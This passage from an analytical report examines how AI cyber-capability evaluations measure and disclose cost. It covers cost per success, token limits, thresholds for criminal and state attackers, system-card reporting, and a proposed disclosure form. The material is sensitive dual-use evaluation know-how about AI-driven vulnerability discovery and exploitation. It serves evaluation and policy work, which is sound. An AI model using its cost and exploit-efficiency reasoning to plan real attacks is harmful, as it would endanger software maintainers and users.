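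Human task length is easier for non-specialists to understand and doesn't depend on token prices. It also helps evaluators choose token limits, since AISI found that a task that takes a human ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. But AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Task length is also a weak guide to harm, because an exploit for a widely used server that takes two hours to develop could do more harm than one for an obscure server that takes two weeks.

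### When price isn't the barrier

A first success may matter more than whether its cost is above or below a threshold. Irregular treats the change from no successes to one as a likely capability boundary. A first success that costs $100,000 wouldn't meet the $10,000 threshold, but it would in about 15 months if costs fell sixfold a year, or in a year if they fell tenfold. A first success on a task that represents a serious attack should therefore trigger an early warning, whatever it cost.

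State attackers need a separate threshold, because a dollar threshold that protects against criminals doesn't constrain an agency with a budget of millions. Wei and colleagues distinguish between targets that an attacker can reset, such as a copy of a program, and targets where earlier attempts have lasting effects, such as a login page that locks an account after several failures. They measure success over repeated attempts for the first kind and on a single attempt for the second. For a state attacking one guarded network, the threshold should be based on the single-attempt success rate, with no limit on spending.

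The evaluator should let the agent prepare on copies of the target's software, because testing an unprepared agent would underestimate the risk. The evaluator then needs 29 failures in a row, each against a freshly reset network, to show at 95% confidence that a prepared agent succeeds on its first attempt less than 10% of the time. At $85 per attempt, about what AISI paid for a long run with Claude Opus 4.6, the tokens would cost about $2,500. Building a realistic network with active defenders would probably cost far more.

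## What an evaluation should publish about cost

Capability evaluations should report how much inference compute they used and what it cost in dollars. Readers can't check or update a cost per finding without the token counts, the prices, the number of runs and the limit on each run, so evaluations should publish those too. If the evaluators searched real software, readers also need to know how many findings turned out to be real and how long people spent checking them. Regulators can then use the same test whether they are worried about attackers with $1,000 or $100,000.

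### The case for publishing

Irregular, AISI, and Pesoli and colleagues all want evaluators to publish more, for somewhat different reasons. Irregular mainly worries about low success rates that look reassuring even though retrying is cheap. It adds that cost figures let evaluators check whether an older or smaller model offers more capability per dollar, and help defenders decide which attacks to prepare for first.

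Costs can also mislead if an evaluation doesn't publish its step limits. In Irregular's two example tasks, the testers stopped runs after 100 steps on the first and after 1,000 on the second. This explains part of why the first cost $3.81 per run and the second $40.18, so the second may not be ten times as demanding.

AISI is more concerned about limits that stop a model too early. Until late 2025, omitting the limit from a report did little harm because many models stopped making progress fairly quickly. AISI and Irregular then found that newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allowed. A low score with no stated limit could now result from either a weak model or a short test, so AISI wants evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. It also admits that its samples were too small to give precise success rates, which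 is a good reason to publish the number of runs as well.

Pesoli and colleagues write about searches of real software. A team that publishes only a count of candidate reports has shown that its model can produce them, but not that the search was worth the money. Publishing only confirmed vulnerabilities is also insufficient, because it leaves out the failed runs, the duplicates and the time that maintainers spent.

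Announcements often emphasise a flaw's age, as with the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Pesoli and colleagues consider age a poor measure of quality or difficulty, since an old flaw may sit in code that no attacker can reach. Somebody may also have found it years ago and kept it secret.

Records of failed runs can be useful in themselves. Pesoli and colleagues report that Firefox engineers saw in their harness logs that the model repeatedly tried to escape the browser's restrictions by tampering with JavaScript's built-in objects. An earlier design change had blocked that route, so the failed runs were evidence that the defence worked.

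Disclosure matters most for models that few people can use. Anyone can rerun a test on a public model and measure the cost, but outsiders can't do that with a model offered only to vetted customers. Pesoli and colleagues argue that the public then can't tell whether the model reduced the total amount of security work or just moved it to maintainers.

### What system cards include

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. According to Irregular, these cards typically give success rates with little or no analysis of cost. It names two exceptions. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a success rate on the CyberGym benchmark, the average cost of a run and the average cost of a successful run. OpenAI's update to the card for GPT-5.2 gave the average cost per success on Irregular's challenges.

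The three Sonnet 4.5 figures are more useful because a reader can work out others from them, including the expected cost per success and the average cost of a failed run:

```
failed run = (average run − success rate × successful run) / (1 − success rate)
```

Irregular published the same three figures for its network task, which give:

```
($40.18 − 0.0416 × $7.15) / (1 − 0.0416) = $41.61
```

A failed run therefore cost almost six times as much as a successful one. A reader can't work this out from a cost per success alone. Tasks that the model never solved have no cost per success, and the averages in the Sonnet 4.5 card don't separate out what Anthropic spent on them.

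The short summaries that many people rely on are harder to interpret. In the executive summary of the 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all of the card's cyber evaluations. Someone who reads only that sentence can't tell whether the two models had the same budget, or whether Opus 5 could match the result with more attempts. Anthropic could add the token limit and the average cost per run in one more sentence.

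Evidence about a single model can also be spread across several documents. According to flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a very critical blog post, the cybersecurity section of the 244-page Mythos Preview card gives no zero-day count, severity breakdown or false-positive rate. The claim that the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities came from the launch posts. The complaint is fair for anyone trying to check that claim against the card, although Carlini and colleagues published some results from human reviewers in their post.

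*Section 3*, an unofficial summary of the card's cyber results, reports that performance was still improving as the token limit increased, so the scores are a lower bound on the model's ability. Such a warning is most useful when the token limit appears beside it. AISI says some organisations now report their limits, but the practice isn't yet consistent.

### Objections to publishing costs

Token prices change quickly, so a dollar figure can go out of date within months. Irregular suggests publishing token counts as well, so that readers can apply new prices. A single total isn't enough, though. At Fable 5.2's prices, a run that used 10 million tokens could cost anywhere from $2 to $400:

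```
all cached input: 10 × $0.20 = $2
all output:       10 × $40   = $400
```

Neither extreme is realistic, and counting each type of token separately removes the uncertainty. With 8.9 million cached input tokens, 1 million fresh ones at $8 per million and 100,000 output tokens, the run would cost $13.78. The date alone doesn't always determine the price. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, also lists a fast mode at twice the normal rate. Evaluators should state the date, the mode and any discount.

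Attackers may not pay list prices, and their tools may be better or worse than the evaluator's, so an evaluator can publish a range of costs. Irregular's cryptography task, for example, cost $224 per success. An attacker who gets tokens from stolen accounts at a tenth of the list price would pay about $22. One whose harness is eleven times less efficient, like the worst in Lu and Chen's comparison, would pay about $2,500. Both figures are below a $10,000 threshold, so the uncertainty wouldn't change the decision.

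Publishing a cost per finding could also reward noisy tools, and counting only confirmed findings doesn't always prevent this. Suppose two tools each find five real flaws. Tool A costs $1,000 to run and produces 100 candidates, while tool B costs $2,000 and produces ten. Each candidate takes an hour to check, at $150 an hour. Counting only the cost of running the tools, tool A costs $200 per real flaw and tool B costs $400. With checking included, tool A costs $3,200 per real flaw and tool B costs $700.

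| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost per candidate | $10 | $200 |
| Running cost per confirmed flaw | $200 | $400 |
| Running and checking cost per confirmed flaw | $3,200 | $700 |

Tool A looks cheaper per confirmed flaw only if the cost leaves out checking. Evaluators therefore also need to publish the hours spent on checking, including those of unpaid maintainers. For open-source software, Pesoli and colleagues would judge a search by the number of accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time.

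A more serious worry is that publishing low figures could advertise cheap attacks. The risk seems small for an average across many tasks, since attackers can learn much the same thing by trying the model. It is greater for the price of an exploit against an unpatched flaw in a named product. Pesoli and colleagues think developers can publish totals for a whole campaign without revealing exploit details or private prompts. But a total can hide one cheap and dangerous task among many expensive ones. A developer could give the cost of each task to a government body such as AISI, then publish it once maintainers have fixed the flaws.

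Carlini and colleagues already use a similar delay for the flaws they find. When they announced their results, over 99% of the flaws still lacked a full patch, so they published hashes of some of their reports and exploits. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file that changes if the file does. They promised to release the documents within 135 days of telling the maintainer. A developer could likewise publish hashes of its cost records and release the records later, so that outsiders could check that nobody had changed them.

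Developers may also consider compute data commercially sensitive. That is a reasonable argument for keeping training compute or serving costs secret, but a weak one for withholding the number of tokens used in an evaluation. Customers can see how many tokens they pay for, so a competitor can buy access and measure the same thing. Companies also discuss efficiency when the results are good. For example, Anthropic promoted Fable 5 at launch as more token-efficient than its earlier models.

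The argument for withholding costs is stronger for a model that competitors can't buy. Even then, Carlini and colleagues published the cost of several Mythos Preview campaigns on the day Anthropic announced the model. If a model has no list price yet, its developer can publish token counts and add a price later.

The last objection is to the expense of full capability curves, which cost much less than they might seem to because evaluators don't need separate runs for each budget. Testing all eight models in the main Cybench comparison by Kassianik and colleagues cost about $331. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so running 50 tasks five times each would cost around $2,500.

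Strong evidence about unsolved tasks costs far more to produce, as the $30,000 test for a $10,000 threshold shows, but publishing the amount spent adds almost nothing to that cost. AISI thinks evaluators may eventually need to predict the results of long runs from shorter, cheaper ones. Evaluators should clearly mark any predicted points, since some tasks are solved only late in a long run.

### A short disclosure form

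Pesoli and colleagues list sixteen fields that every report on an AI-driven vulnerability search should include. They designed the list for searches of real software, so a benchmark needs only some of the fields. The form below fits all sixteen into ten lines and adds two more lines, one for the limits AISI wants reported and one for the spending on unsolved tasks that Irregular wants reported.

| Line | What to publish | Fields from the list of sixteen |
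|---|---|---|
| **Every evaluation** | | |
| 1. Limits | Maximum tokens, steps, dollars and time per run | Added |
| 2. Tokens and prices | Fresh input, cached input and output tokens; machine costs; prices and their date | Compute, API and tooling cost |
| 3. Runs | Successes, failures and refusals for each task, and the cost of failed runs | Run count and failed-run cost |
| 4. Unsolved tasks | Amount spent on each, including human help | Added |
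| 5. Harness | What it does and how long it took to build | Scaffold engineering effort |
| 6. Proof of success | The oracle or other evidence | Grounding evidence |
| **Searches of real software only** | | |
| 7. Candidates | Number before and after removing duplicates | Raw count; deduplicated count |
| 8. Reports | Number sent, number accepted and who accepted them | Submitted count; accepted count; precision |
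| 9. Seriousness | Severity ratings, and whether an attacker could use each flaw | Severity distribution; exploitability status |
| 10. People's time | Hours spent on validation, impact assessment and maintainers' review | Three separate fields for hours |
| 11. Fixes | Patches and tests shipped so far, with the date | Patch and test status |
| 12. First useful finding | Time and money spent before it | Time to first useful finding |

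An evaluator can fill in most of the first six lines from the logs. People need to record the hours for line 10 as they work, because they are unlikely to remember them accurately months later.

A complete entry for a benchmark task can be very short. This invented example uses the $13.78 run from above:

```
Limits:      50 million tokens, 12 hours
Average run: 8.9M cached input, 1M fresh input, 0.1M output = $13.78
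Prices:      Fable 5.2 list prices, November 2026, normal speed
Task A:      200 runs, 4 successes, 0 refusals, $2,756 spent
Task B:      200 runs, 0 successes, 0 refusals, $2,756 spent
Harness:     shell and debugger, 40 hours to build, no human help
Success:     exploit reads a secret file on the test server
```

Readers can calculate that a success on task A costs $689 on average. By the rule of three, a success on task B probably costs more than about $920. If prices halve, readers can halve both figures without a new test.

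### Three published reports, line by line

The table applies the form to the Mythos Preview post by Carlini and colleagues (mainly its OpenBSD search), Carney's presentation of the AI Cyber Challenge results, and the Cybench tests by Kassianik and colleagues. The last six lines don't apply to Cybench because it is a benchmark.

| Line | Mythos Preview post | AI Cyber Challenge results | Cybench study |
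|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limits | No | No | Yes: up to $2.10 per attempt |
| 2. Tokens and prices | Partly: under $20,000 in total | Partly: $359,000 in total, $82,000 of it on models | Mostly: costs, token curves and run dates |
| 3. Runs | Partly: about 1,000 runs | Partly: each team's share of correct submissions | Yes: 114 or 117 attempts per model, with refusals |
| 4. Unsolved tasks | No | No | No |
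| 5. Harness | Partly: design but not hours | Partly: code but not hours | Partly: design but not hours |
| 6. Proof of success | Yes: memory-error detector | Yes: input that causes a crash | Yes: hidden string |
| 7. Candidates | No | No | – |
| 8. Reports | No | Partly: 54 planted flaws found | – |
| 9. Seriousness | Partly: most critical flaw described | No | – |
| 10. People's time | No | No | – |
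| 11. Fixes | Partly: under 1% of all findings fully patched | Partly: 43 planted flaws patched | – |
| 12. First useful finding | No | Partly: one team scored in under five minutes | – |

The Cybench study comes closest to completing its part of the form, though a benchmark is much easier to document than a search of real software. Kassianik and colleagues also list what their costs leave out, such as infrastructure and analysts' time, which more evaluators should do. They don't break down spending on unsolved challenges, but a reader can use their limit to work out how little those failures prove. Three failed attempts at $2.10 each are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 63%. An unsolved challenge shows only that a success probably costs more than about $3.30, and this lower bound falls if the attempts stopped early.

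Carney's figures are harder to reuse. The teams' systems sent 1.9 million queries to models for $82,000, or about four cents per query, but nobody can recalculate that cost at new prices without knowing how long the queries were. The $152 per "task success" also needs explaining. The accuracy figures are more informative. Between 43% and 95% of a team's submissions were correct, so some systems would have given a maintainer far more bad reports to read than others. Zhang and colleagues later published the spending limits and each team's costs, which fills some of the gaps.

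Carlini and colleagues' OpenBSD result would be much clearer if they had given the exact number of findings instead of "several dozen". They also didn't publish the cost of the several thousand Linux scans that produced no remote exploit, which matters even more to anyone modelling attackers.

The missing hours could easily change the totals too. When Carlini and colleagues published their post, contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports by hand. If each check took an hour at $150, the checking would have cost $29,700. That is about 1.5 times as much as the whole OpenBSD search, though the reports came from many projects.
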